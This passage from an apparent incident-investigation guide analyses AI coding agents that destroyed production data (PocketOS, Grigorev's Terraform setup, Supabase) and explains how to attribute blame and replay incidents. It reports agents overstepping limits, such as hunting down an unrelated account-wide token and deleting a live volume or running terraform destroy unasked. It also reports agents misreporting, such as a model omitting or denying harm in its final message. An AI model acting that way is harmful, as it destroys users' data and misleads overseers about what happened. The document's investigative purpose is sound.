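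There are also good reasons to call the violation a model error. The rule was clear, and the model only had to stop and ask. Vendors sell these agents on their ability to follow written instructions, so an agent that ignores one fails at its central function. If only enforced rules counted, an agent would be free to do anything its login allowed, and there would be no difference between permissions and authorisation. Many sensible instructions also can't be enforced in software. No access setting can express "don't rewrite the parts my colleague is working on", so users need models that follow such rules.

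The two arguments are compatible, because the first is about the system's design and the second is about the model's conduct. An investigator should record a model error if the rule was in the input and the model broke it, and a design fault if the organisation relied on an instruction where it could easily have enforced the rule. For a freeze on a live database, fixing the design fault seems more important for preventing another loss, because a read-only login would block the write even when the model made a mistake, while a better model would only break the freeze less often.

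The same reasoning applies to requests to plan without acting. A Hacker News commenter complained that Gemini CLI started making changes even when asked only for a plan, unless the user forbade it in capital letters. The commenter wanted a switch to stop the agent from editing or running anything. With that switch on, an attempt to edit would still be a model error, but the user's files would not change.

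## Examining permissions and environment separation

Even when the records show that the model made the decisive mistake, investigators still have to explain why the agent was able to carry it out. This requires different evidence: which credentials the agent could reach, what each one allowed, and how the agent came to have access to it.

### Mapping what the agent could reach

The investigator can turn the list of credentials made at the start into an access map. The first entry should be the credential that the harmful command used, which the hosting provider's audit log can identify more reliably than the agent can. The other credentials matter too, because the agent might have done the same damage with a different one. For each, the map should record:

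- who issued it, who requested it, and for what job
- which operations it allows, in which environments and on which systems
- where it was on the day, and how the agent obtained it
- which backups the same login or the same command could delete

A credential's name doesn't reliably show what it allows. A token (a string of characters that works like a password for software) labeled "staging" may still give access to production. The investigator can check by using it for something harmless, such as listing the production databases. If that works, the two environments aren't separate for anyone who holds the token. To find out whether the token can also delete, the investigator should create one of the same kind in an empty test account and try a deletion there.

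An agent can delete the original data and then its backups if one login has rights over both. The provider may also delete the backups automatically when the original is deleted, in which case a single command removes both.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database with one request to Railway, its hosting provider. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and that it was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes.

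The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, the storage on which a database keeps its data. It needed a token to do that, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses that lead to a service. The agent used it to send Railway this instruction:

`mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }`

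Railway deleted the volume, along with its backups, without asking for confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On the Saturday, as people arrived to collect cars, Crane helped his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

The instruction identifies the volume only by a string of characters, which doesn't show whether it belongs to staging or production, so the agent had to look that up. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. The agent wrote this after the event, but it suggests something to check. If staging and production did share a volume, even an agent confined to staging could have destroyed the live data. If production had its own, the agent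 picked the wrong volume and the token allowed the deletion. Railway calls it a production volume, which suggests the agent picked the wrong one but doesn't rule out sharing. A record of which services had the volume attached would show whether the environments shared it.

Crane presents the confession as proof that the agent broke every safety rule it had. The only rule the confession quotes at length forbids destructive git commands, and deleting a volume is not a git command. The clearer problem is that nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes overeager behaviour, such as using a credential the agent happened to find, from honest mistakes, such as mistaking a shared resource for a test one. The PocketOS agent seems to have done both. Its search for a token isn't unique, since Anthropic's own incident log includes an agent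 that began looking through files for other tokens after a login error.

### Railway's response and Cursor's silence

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Mahmoud Abdelwahab for Railway, confirms most of Crane's account. The token had account-wide access, the broadest Railway offers. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API, the interface for software, took effect immediately. On Railway's forum, sungkhum asked in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* what the company would do about this, and a reply on Railway's behalf gave the same explanation.

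Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API. Anyone who tested the API a few weeks later would have found deletions reversible and might have concluded that PocketOS could have undone this one.

Crane reports that Railway's chief executive responded to the deletion by saying it "1000% shouldn't be possible". If the head of the company that issued the token was wrong about what it could do, an investigator shouldn't rely on anyone's memory of a credential's scope.

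Cursor does not appear to have responded publicly. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time Railway had recovered the data (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026). Without Cursor's account, the case against it is incomplete. Crane quotes its advertised "Destructive Guardrails" but doesn't say whether his copy was set to run commands without asking. If it was, nobody had a chance to refuse the request. Otherwise, either somebody approved it or a safeguard failed.

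| Entry in the map | PocketOS | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | Railway API token in a file on the user's machine | Crane and Abdelwahab |
| Purpose | Adding and removing custom domains | Crane |
| Actual scope | Everything in the Railway account | Abdelwahab |
| How the agent obtained it | It searched for a token and found this one | Crane; no published trajectory |
| Chance to undo | None through the API, 48 hours through the dashboard | Abdelwahab |
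| Backups | The same command removed them from the customer's view; Railway held others off site | Abdelwahab |
| Staging and production | No barrier for this token; a shared volume is possible | Inference |

### Where the reports conflict

The date is the easiest conflict to resolve. Balinov's *5 Lessons from the 9-Second AI Agent That Deleted a Production Database* gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April 2026 was a Saturday. Crane places the deletion on a Friday afternoon, one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, which makes it the 24th. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* gives the same date. The error may come from the date of Crane's post, which TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* gives as the 25th.

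Reports also disagree about the credential. Crane and Railway both describe a Railway token, and the request went to Railway's address. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) is therefore wrong to call it an AWS key, a credential for Amazon's cloud service.

A more important disagreement is over which kinds of token Railway offered. Crane wrote that customers could not limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including one limited to a single project and environment, but concedes that Railway's token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious. Balinov's reading of Railway's documentation reconciles much of this. A customer could limit a token to one environment, but no token could allow domain changes while forbidding volume deletions.

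Balinov correctly points out that a token limited to staging could not have touched the production volume. But this token was for managing domains, which PocketOS's customers presumably used to reach the live service. If so, it needed access to production, and even the narrowest token that could do the job might have been able to delete the database. PocketOS could have kept the token away from the agent, but only Railway could have ensured that an agent that found it couldn't do damage with it.

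Crane's first post described three months of reservations as gone. On 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered the data, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data" back. Neither gives a count of records, so the claim of full recovery depends on Railway's statement, which Crane has not contradicted. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry, still lists "significant data loss". Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports the recovery but then quotes Crane's line about lost reservations as if it were still true. Both sources also mention a 30-hour outage, but Crane gave 30 hours as the time he had waited for Railway to tell him whether it could recover anything. By then his customers were already working from the old copy.

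### Granted, default and discovered access

The investigator should next work out how the agent got each piece of access. A user may have granted it knowingly. It may have been on by default, as on Replit, where a single database served both development and live data. Or the agent may have found it, as with the PocketOS token.

Freedom of the Press Foundation writes that the developer gave the model access to production, but Crane says the agent found the token. The difference matters for responsibility, because leaving a token where an agent can read it is careless but doesn't give the agent permission to use it.

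One credential can fall under more than one heading. The PocketOS agent found the token, but the token's broad access was close to a default, since Abdelwahab admits that the easiest option gave more access than the work required. Crane knew the token existed but says he did not know it could delete volumes. An investigator who writes only "the user stored the token" leaves out the breadth of its access, which Railway controlled.

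### Grigorev's course site

Two months earlier, Alexey Grigorev lost a production database through access he had granted on purpose. He runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online, and he described the night of 26 February 2026 in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, on his newsletter alexeyondata. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases from a written description. Terraform lists the real systems it manages in a state file, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes every system on that list.

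Grigorev was moving a new website to Amazon's cloud. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added it to the Terraform setup that already ran the live course platform, although Claude had advised keeping the two apart. The loss then developed as follows:

1. He had changed laptops, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore found no record of any existing systems and began creating everything again.
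2. He noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.
3. He asked the agent to identify the duplicates and delete only those.
4. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new laptop and pointed the agent to it for comparison.
5. The agent unpacked the folder, replacing the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform.
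6. The agent announced that `terraform destroy` would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates one by one. Grigorev thought this logical and let it continue.

The command deleted the database, the network and the servers. They had held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. The automated backups disappeared too.

Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a configuration slip after Grigorev changed laptops, which left the software unable to distinguish live systems from disposable ones. The missing state file started the trouble, but restoring the correct record of the live systems made the final command destructive. Before step 5, the file should have listed only what the cancelled run had created, so `terraform destroy` would have been a reasonable cleanup command, removing the duplicates and leaving the course platform intact. An access map that listed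 only the agent's login would miss this change, because the login was the same throughout. In such cases, the map also needs an entry for whatever determines which systems a command acts on, such as a state file, a connection address or the current folder.

Terraform normally lists everything it is about to destroy, which here would have included the production database, and waits for someone to type "yes". Grigorev mentions an "auto-approve command" in his timeline, which skips the confirmation, but he doesn't say who added the option.

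Amazon's support staff found a backup that Grigorev could not see in his own account, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One of the restored tables had 1,943,200 rows. Railway also held copies that its customer couldn't see. A customer who finds no backups listed after a deletion therefore has reason to call the provider immediately, but neither of these customers could have counted on the provider having a copy.

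### Supabase and the television edit

In July 2026 a developer connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal web project, hosted on Supabase, and let it fix problems on its own. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, the agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. Prisma can use a disposable "shadow" database for this, but the agent gave it the live database's address instead. Prisma cleared all 22 tables. Antipov, citing the developer's Reddit post, reports that Prisma then began rebuilding them from outdated files, so two tables missing from those files disappeared. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

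The user had knowingly granted the access here, but the tool's design also matters. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, written for Prisma, Madden (2026) explains that the tool wipes the shadow database on every run without a confirmation prompt. He calls such losses "tool failures". Madden was promoting a new version of Prisma without shadow databases, so he had a reason to blame the old design, but he was also admitting a fault in his own company's product. The command is named for comparing, which gives little warning that it can erase data. However, Prisma's documentation warns against using the live database's address for the shadow database, and the agent could have read that warning.

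The public evidence is weakest for the Swedish edition of *The Challenge*, an athletic competition show. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* repeats a claim, made by unnamed sources to the newspaper Aftonbladet, that an AI agent with access to the production server deleted the finished season. The raw footage survived, but the backup system had failed, so the editors had to edit the season again. TV4, the channel that commissioned the show, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI.

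Aftonbladet's sources and TV4 could both be right. If a person gave an agent too much access and the agent then deleted the season, "the human factor" describes the person's decision to grant that access. The phrase would also fit a person deleting the files by hand. Without the server's log, an outsider can't tell which TV4 meant.

| Case | How the agent got the access | What the user knew |
|---|---|---|
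| Replit | Default: one database for development and live data | Lemkin says he didn't know |
| Grigorev | Granted | That the agent could run Terraform, but not that the state file now covered the live platform |
| PocketOS | Came upon a token that was broad almost by default | That the token existed, but not what it could delete |
| Supabase | Granted | That the agent was connected to the live database |
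| Television edit | Granted, according to unnamed sources | Not public |

### Why access can always be blamed

An agent can't delete a database it can't reach, so no deletion would have happened without access. Because this is true of every case, it can't help distinguish one from another.

Balinov comes close to this mistake when he says the root cause at PocketOS was production credentials on a developer's laptop, "not the agent's judgment". His emphasis on access is sound advice for prevention, because an organisation can quickly change a token's scope and can't retrain the model. But treating access as the root cause would excuse any model, however reckless, as long as its token worked.

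An investigator can check whether the agent had more access than its task required. In the PocketOS case, the agent didn't need permission to delete production storage to fix a login problem in staging, so its access was excessive. By contrast, an agent that removes expired customer records from a live database must be able to delete from production. If it deletes current customers' records instead, the investigator can't blame the permission itself, though a limit on how many records the agent could delete at once might still have been sensible.

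### The substitution test

The agent's choice needs a separate test. Safety investigators in fields such as aviation use the substitution test for human error, in which they ask whether a competent person with the same access and information would have done the same thing. If many would have, the situation probably explains the act better than any defect in the person who did it.

The test is easiest to follow in an accident that didn't involve an AI. On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, was repairing a standby database server that had stopped copying the main one. The repair needed an empty data folder on the standby, so the engineer ran a command to delete the existing folder, then realised a second or two later that it had run on the main server. About 4.5 GB of roughly 300 GB remained, and GitLab permanently lost about six hours of changes to its database.

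A database engineer doing that repair needed permission to delete such folders, so the access was reasonable. Deleting the folder on the standby was also a sensible step. The error was deleting it on the wrong one of two similarly named machines, late in the evening, during an emergency. Plenty of competent engineers could have made the same mistake, so the test points to how the servers were labelled and why the backups failed. It also shows that an agent deleting a live database doesn't prove that something is wrong with the model, though people often assume it does.

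In the PocketOS case, some of the agent's decisions are easier to excuse than others. A competent person could easily have missed how broad the token's access was, since Crane had missed it too. Deleting a volume may also have had some logic, because wiping the storage and starting again fixes a mismatched password in certain database setups, and developers sometimes do this in disposable test environments. But few competent engineers would take a token from an unrelated file and delete a volume without checking which one it was or asking its owner. On Crane's account, the model made a serious error and the access was also too wide.

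In Grigorev's case, the result depends on whose information the investigator uses. Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, found the agent's proposal to run `terraform destroy` logical, and allowing it was understandable because he hadn't noticed that the agent had replaced the state file. The agent had made that change itself, so the evidence was in its trajectory unless compaction had removed it. A competent person who had just swapped in the live platform's state file should not then have told Terraform to destroy everything recorded in it, so the command was a poor one for the agent to propose.

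### Objections to the test

People who know how an incident ended tend to be sure they would have checked. To reduce this bias, the investigator can show the trajectory up to the decisive step to several engineers who haven't heard about the loss and ask what they would do next. Their answers will differ, but the range is more informative than one investigator's idea of what a competent person would do.

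It is also hard to give a person and a model the same information. An employee may remember from last month which database is live, while a model starts with whatever the scaffold sends it. Abdelwahab argues that a human knows staging from production even if the API treats them alike. The comparison can also be unfair to the person, because a model can read a tool's whole manual in seconds. A fair version of the test should include what the agent could easily have looked up and leave out anything it had no way to learn.

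Another difficulty is that common practice may be bad practice. Madden admits that many developers give agents production credentials because it is convenient. If nine out of ten engineers would have done the same, that is a reason not to single out one engineer, but the practice can still be careless.

The strongest reason for caution is that an agent acts far more often than a person. Suppose an engineer and an agent each choose the wrong server once in 10,000 commands. The engineer runs 20 such commands a week and makes the mistake about once in ten years. The agent runs 2,000 a week and makes it about every five weeks. The agent is as reliable per command as the engineer, but it makes mistakes too often to be given the same access.

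For this reason, passing the test can't show that the permissions were acceptable. The investigator should also ask whether a competent administrator, knowing that an agent would use this access, would have allowed it for this task. In the Supabase case, the answer is probably no, even if the shadow database would have fooled many people.

### Whether a click counts as consent

Companies often point out that the user approved the command. How much that proves depends on how people treat approval prompts. Most of the published figures on this come from Anthropic. An engineering post from earlier in 2026 reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, gives 97%.

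A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since nearly all the commands may deserve approval. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% once testers had seen 50 or more prompts.

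Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with automatic review, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers were also working in an environment set up for the study, with nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. However, they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The rate could be quite different for a developer protecting a live database, but it would have to be several times higher before a click was good evidence that the developer understood what they were approving.

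A person who understands a command and wants it will click "approve", but so will a person who hasn't read it. The click is therefore only weak evidence that the person understood the command.

Many users have also chosen not to see the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. These users have accepted a general risk, but it would be a stretch to say they agreed to a particular deletion weeks later.

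People seem to look harder at some requests than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people read plans. Approval of a plan that said "delete the production database" would be much better evidence of consent than approval of a shell command that came after dozens of others.

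Grigorev's case fits this pattern. When Terraform showed him a long list of resources it was creating, he saw that something was wrong and cancelled the run. Within an hour, the agent told him in one plausible sentence that another method would be cleaner, and he let it go ahead. He might well have stopped it again if the screen had shown Terraform's list of everything it was about to destroy. At PocketOS, a prompt showing the exact request would have helped much less, because the request contained only the volume's ID.

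An investigator should record the approval as a fact and decide separately whether the user consented. Evidence for consent includes the text on the screen, the number of prompts the user had already answered, the time between the prompt and the click, and whether the user could have known which system the command would affect. If the prompt hid the target, or the user answered within a second, the log is at most evidence that somebody pressed the button.

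## Replaying the incident with one part changed

An investigator can learn from the records what the model read, which command ran and what the login allowed, but not whether the database would have survived with a different model, scaffold or login. To find that out, the investigator can replay the incident, which means running it again in a safe copy of the environment, usually with one part changed.

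Comparing two rival products is no substitute for replaying the incident. *Inside the Scaffold* points out that if two agents use different models, nobody can tell whether the scaffold or the model explains a difference in their behaviour.

### Setting up the replay

The investigator starts by copying the environment as it was before the loss, including the project files, the database, the settings and the exact version of each tool. The copy should contain invented data and fake credentials and have no connection to any live system, because the agent has to be free to do damage in it.

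The investigator then restores the trajectory to just before the decisive error, so that the model receives exactly what the scaffold sent it at that step, including any compaction summaries. Starting just before the first visible sign of trouble would often be too late, because in the runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the decisive error typically came about nine steps before that sign.

A restored copy can look right and still behave differently from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), using 24 saved states of a benchmark whose tools sometimes fail at random. They replaced the model with a fixed script, so any difference had to come from the environment. The restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when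 tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the position in the random-number sequence that determined when a tool would fail. When they restored that position too, every copy matched the original run.

An investigator should therefore check a restored run against the original record, not just against another restored run. None of the mismatches in this experiment changed the final score, so it is unclear how much they matter in practice.

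The investigator then runs the unchanged copy many times, because hosted models can answer the same input differently even at their least random setting, as *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) notes. If the failure never recurs in these runs, the investigator can't test whether changing a part prevents it.

A program should check whether each run caused harm, for example by counting the rows left in the database. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) replayed 96 reported incidents and found that Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

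### Eight combinations for a Replit-like case

Two versions each of the model, the scaffold and the permissions give eight combinations to run. For a case like Replit's, the investigator could compare the original model with another from the same period. The changed scaffold could differ from the original only by repeating the rule from `replit.md` before every database command. The two permission setups would be one shared database and a separate one for development.

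Adding one feature to the scaffold is better than replacing it with a different one. A different scaffold may lack the tools that appear in the restored history, and if the result changed, the investigator wouldn't know which of the many differences between the two scaffolds was responsible.

The rates in this table are invented to show how to read the results.

| Model | Scaffold | Database | Tried a forbidden change | Lost live rows |
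|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Shared | 40% | 40% |
| Replacement | Original | Shared | 10% | 10% |
| Original | Rule repeated | Shared | 10% | 10% |
| Replacement | Rule repeated | Shared | 8% | 8% |
| Original | Original | Separate | 40% | 0% |
| Replacement | Original | Separate | 10% | 0% |
| Original | Rule repeated | Separate | 10% | 0% |
| Replacement | Rule repeated | Separate | 8% | 0% |

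Separating the databases prevents every loss here without changing what the agent tries to do. An investigator who counted only losses would see four zeros and might conclude that the two models were equally careful. The last four combinations are still worth running, because an agent that can't reach the data it expects may look for another credential, as the PocketOS agent did.

Replacing the model cuts forbidden attempts by 30 percentage points in the original scaffold but by only 2 points in a scaffold that repeats the rule. Medical trials that test two treatments together face the same problem. Under the formulas in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), the model's main effect is the average of the two reductions, 16 points, and the interaction is half the difference between them, 14 points. The main effect alone would mislead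 because replacing the model doesn't cut attempts by 16 points in either scaffold.

Some questions can be answered without running the model. To learn whether a read-only login would have blocked the recorded command, the investigator can send that command to the copy with the narrower login, and one run is enough. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) automates this kind of test by taking some parts of a run from the record and executing the others with new code. On six recorded failures with simulated model outputs, its tests failed when the code was faulty and passed when it contained a suitable guard. A passing test shows that the repair stops the recorded command, but the model might still have found another way to do the damage.

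### How many runs it takes

If an agent deletes the data in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing at least one deletion in n runs is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Ten runs give a chance of only about 10%. To reach 95%, the investigator needs 299 runs:

1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.95

The same calculation limits what an investigator can conclude from a clean result. If 299 runs produce no deletion, the true rate is probably below 1%, but it may not be zero. Wang and colleagues calculate that with 15 clean runs, the rate could still be as high as about 20%.

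Comparing two versions takes far more runs. Suppose the original scaffold leads to a deletion in 1% of runs and the changed one in 0.2%. The investigator wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The usual approximation for the number of runs with each version is:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two deletion rates, and 7.85 follows from the 80% and the 5%. With these rates:

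n ≈ 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0020) ÷ 0.008² ≈ 1,460

Even then, the investigator would expect only about 15 deletions with one version and 3 with the other. The approximation is rough for such small counts, and a standard correction raises the figure to about 1,700.

If the effect of changing one part doesn't depend on the other two, running all eight combinations takes only 365 runs of each, rather than 1,460. Every comparison can then pool four combinations on each side. Interactions are harder to detect. If the effect of changing the model differs between the two scaffolds by as much as its average effect, detecting that difference takes roughly four times as many runs as detecting the average effect.

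### Starting late in the trajectory

An investigator can avoid most of this work by starting each run just before the dangerous decision. Suppose the agent finds an empty-looking database during a freeze in one run out of 40, and then deletes something 40% of the time, for an overall deletion rate of 1%. If every run starts at the empty database, six runs are enough for a 95% chance of seeing a deletion. Detecting a change that cuts deletions fivefold, from 40% to 8%, would take about 25 runs per version instead of 1,460.

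However, a replay that starts late leaves out how the agent got into that situation. A scaffold that reported the database's condition earlier might have kept the agent out of it, but a late replay would not show that benefit. A replacement model would also inherit reasoning and mistakes that it might never have produced. Because a late replay tests what a model does next in a given situation, the investigator should also run some sessions from the beginning and count how many reach that situation.

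When it isn't obvious which step to change, Shah's tool is meant to find it. The tool holds the earlier steps fixed, lets the model choose one step again and then runs the session to the end many times. If step 4 was the real mistake, choosing again at step 2 also gives the agent a new chance at step 4, so step 2 appears to matter even if it was harmless. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which choosing again still improves the outcome. The method found the right step in small artificial cases with a known answer, but Shah did not test it on real incidents.

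An investigator can use even fewer resources by asking the model only for its next action and executing nothing. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) does this with two versions of the model's input and compares the answers over repeated samples. In the invented case of the lost freeze, the investigator could put the missing sentence back into the summary and count how often the model still proposed dropping the table.

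### What replays of real incidents have found

Wang and colleagues have gone furthest in applying this method to reported accidents. They built 108 replays of their 96 incidents, nearly all with a matching control that lacked only the reported cause. Five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with that cause present, and in at most 1% of control sessions.

In the Replit replay, the agent has to repair a search function in a demo application during a code freeze. Preview, testing and production share a database, and the project's tests recreate the table of executives each time they run. An agent that runs the tests to check its repair therefore wipes all 1,206 records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. The models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

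This is good evidence that a shared database could have turned ordinary testing into a data loss, but much weaker evidence about what happened to Lemkin. The replay assumes that a test run cleared the table, which is one possible explanation, but the agent named `npm run db:push` in its own account. The replays also did not use the model that Replit was running.

The overall figure also combines models with very different results. GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the records in 60 further runs. Wang and colleagues also ran the same case three times in each of two commercial scaffolds, Codex with GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Both agents asked for permission, and no records were lost.

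In another replayed incident, changing the scaffold made no difference. The agent had to reorganise files whose contents were stored in Apple's iCloud, leaving only empty placeholders on the machine. It copied the placeholders and deleted the originals. Both commercial agents lost the files in all three runs, and so did the same models in a much simpler scaffold. The controls lost no files. Changing the model could help, however, since the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not lose the files when Wang and colleagues tested it later.

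Wang and colleagues also took 208 harmful sessions, went back to the first harmful step and let the same model choose again five times, with one edit to its input. One edit added a warning about the hazard, and another removed the user's request for the harmful step. Because any extra text might change a model's behaviour, they compared added text with an irrelevant note of the same length. In 118 sessions, at least one edit cut the harm by half or more, and in 62 of those, several different edits did. In 42 other sessions, the model kept taking the harmful step even with a warning directly before it.

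Researchers have used similar methods on benchmark failures. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, Min and colleagues returned to 590 points where a scaffold had compacted the history, then continued each run both with the new summary and with a fuller history. An investigator who suspects that compaction removed a rule needs a similar comparison.

*CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step at a time and reruns the later ones. It counts a step as a cause if any of several replacements turns failure into success. This standard is loose, because a good enough replacement might rescue a run from an error made elsewhere. When the later steps can't be executed, the tool predicts their results, so those cases aren't true replays. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that none of the replay methods they examined came with a figure for how often a restored run matched the original.

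Replays of this kind can be cheap. At list prices, Wang and colleagues' main runs cost roughly two cents per session, so two sets of 1,460 sessions would cost about $50. But their sessions typically lasted only 3 to 12 turns, and replaying several hours' work would cost far more.

### ANCHOR: nine models in two scaffolds

The invented table included an interaction between model and scaffold. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from October, suggests that real ones can be large. It gave coding agents 358 programming tasks with instructions modelled on those real developers give. An agent might have to reproduce a bug before fixing it, leave certain files alone or report which commands it ran. Fixed rules and a model acting as judge marked each of 3,436 checklist items as passed or failed.

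The study covered ten models and two open-source scaffolds, OpenCode and Cline. The best result was Claude Opus 4.8's in Cline, which passed 69.0% of the items but met every requirement on only 19.0% of tasks. Opus ran in Cline alone, which leaves nine models for a comparison of the scaffolds:

| Model | Items passed in OpenCode | Items passed in Cline | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-Flash | 34.3% | 48.4% | +14.1 |
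| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.5% | 49.0% | +10.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 56.3% | 59.1% | +2.8 |
| GLM-5 | 58.0% | 60.6% | +2.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 60.0% | 60.5% | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6% | 63.7% | −2.9 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.9% | 62.9% | −5.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus | 51.7% | 45.0% | −6.7 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 58.5% | 30.8% | −27.7 |
| Average | 54.6% | 53.3% | −1.3 |

Changing the scaffold moved the typical model's score by about 8 points, up for some models and down for others. The gains and losses mostly cancelled out, so the scaffolds' average scores were close.

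A two-way split of the variance makes this more precise. It predicts each score from the overall average, the model's usual distance from that average and the scaffold's usual distance from it. Whatever the prediction misses counts as interaction. For GPT-5.4-Mini in Cline, the prediction is 54.0 − 9.3 − 0.7 = 44.0, but the actual score was 30.8. The squared contributions, added up over all 18 scores, come to:

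1,439 (model) + 8 (scaffold) + 577 (interaction) = 2,024

The model therefore accounts for 71.1% of the variance, the scaffold for 0.4% and their interaction for 28.5%.

The last share is the least reliable. Zhu and colleagues ran each combination once, so the split can't separate a true interaction from chance variation between runs. Two models, GPT-5.4-Mini and Qwen-3.5-Flash, also produce about four fifths of it. Without them, the shares become 88.8%, 0.03% and 11.2%. A change of half a point could easily be chance, but a fall of 27.7 points across 358 tasks probably isn't. GPT-5.4-Mini also completed fewer tasks in Cline than in OpenCode without extra instructions (23.1% against 31.2%), which suggests that GPT-5.4-Mini and Cline work badly together in general.

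### Why "model or scaffold?" may have no single answer

Suppose GPT-5.4-Mini ignores an instruction while running in Cline. An investigator who replays the case in OpenCode would probably see much better behaviour and blame Cline. Another who keeps Cline but switches to GPT-5.4 would also see much better behaviour and blame GPT-5.4-Mini. Both experiments are sound, and each shows a change that would have helped.

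It is also hard to call either part defective in general, because a scaffold that hurts one model can help another. GPT-5.4-Mini beats Qwen-3.5-Flash by 24 points in OpenCode but loses to it by 18 in Cline. The most accurate finding would be that this model and this scaffold work badly together, which doesn't settle how to divide the responsibility.

Reading the failed runs may not reveal a problem with the scaffold. When Zhu and colleagues had a model label 20,726 failures by cause, it attributed only 6.9% to interference from the scaffold. They warn that this figure doesn't measure the scaffold's whole effect, because a coding model that appeared to overlook an instruction might have noticed it with a different scaffold.

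The 71% figure isn't a general estimate of how often the model is to blame either. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SNARE*, ran five models in four scaffolds and counted actions outside the user's request, which are closer to an accidental deletion than a missed reporting rule is. Over 10,000 runs, the scaffold mattered most. Other studies divide the variation differently again:

| Study | What it measured | Model | Scaffold | Other |
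|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Following developers' instructions | 71.1% | 0.4% | Interaction 28.5% |
| Qu and colleagues, *SNARE* | Actions outside the request | 20.8% | 56.1% | Interaction 23.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Harm in replayed incidents | 2% | One scaffold only | Differences between incidents 75% |

These shares depend on what each study varied. In *SNARE*, the OpenHands scaffold had an average rate of 36%, while the other three were between 11% and 16%. Leaving OpenHands out would probably have made the choice of scaffold look much less important.

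A small average effect can also hide large effects in opposite directions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found that scaffolds explained only 0.5% of the variation in 60,112 safety test results. Yet a scaffold that splits a question among several copies of the model lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 on the same questions about flattering the user. An investigator can't rely on any of these averages and has to test the combination that was running when the data disappeared.

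### Retired models, lost environments and artificial tests

Developers withdraw old models, so the model that made the decision may no longer be available. In the Replit case, it is not certain which model that was. Replaying the incident with a newer model can show that the accident is still possible, but if the newer model behaves well, that is weak evidence about the original. The five current models in Wang and colleagues' study caused no harm in 51 replays. Older or weaker models reproduced the harm in 23 of those 51, with nothing else changed.

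The environment may be gone too, especially if the agent deleted the only copy. Wang and colleagues failed to reproduce 12 incidents, even after extra attempts. Seven of these involved destructive commands or cloud systems, and the public reports included the harmful command but little of the session that led to it. An investigator who has to guess the missing history can show that a mechanism could have caused the incident, but not that it did.

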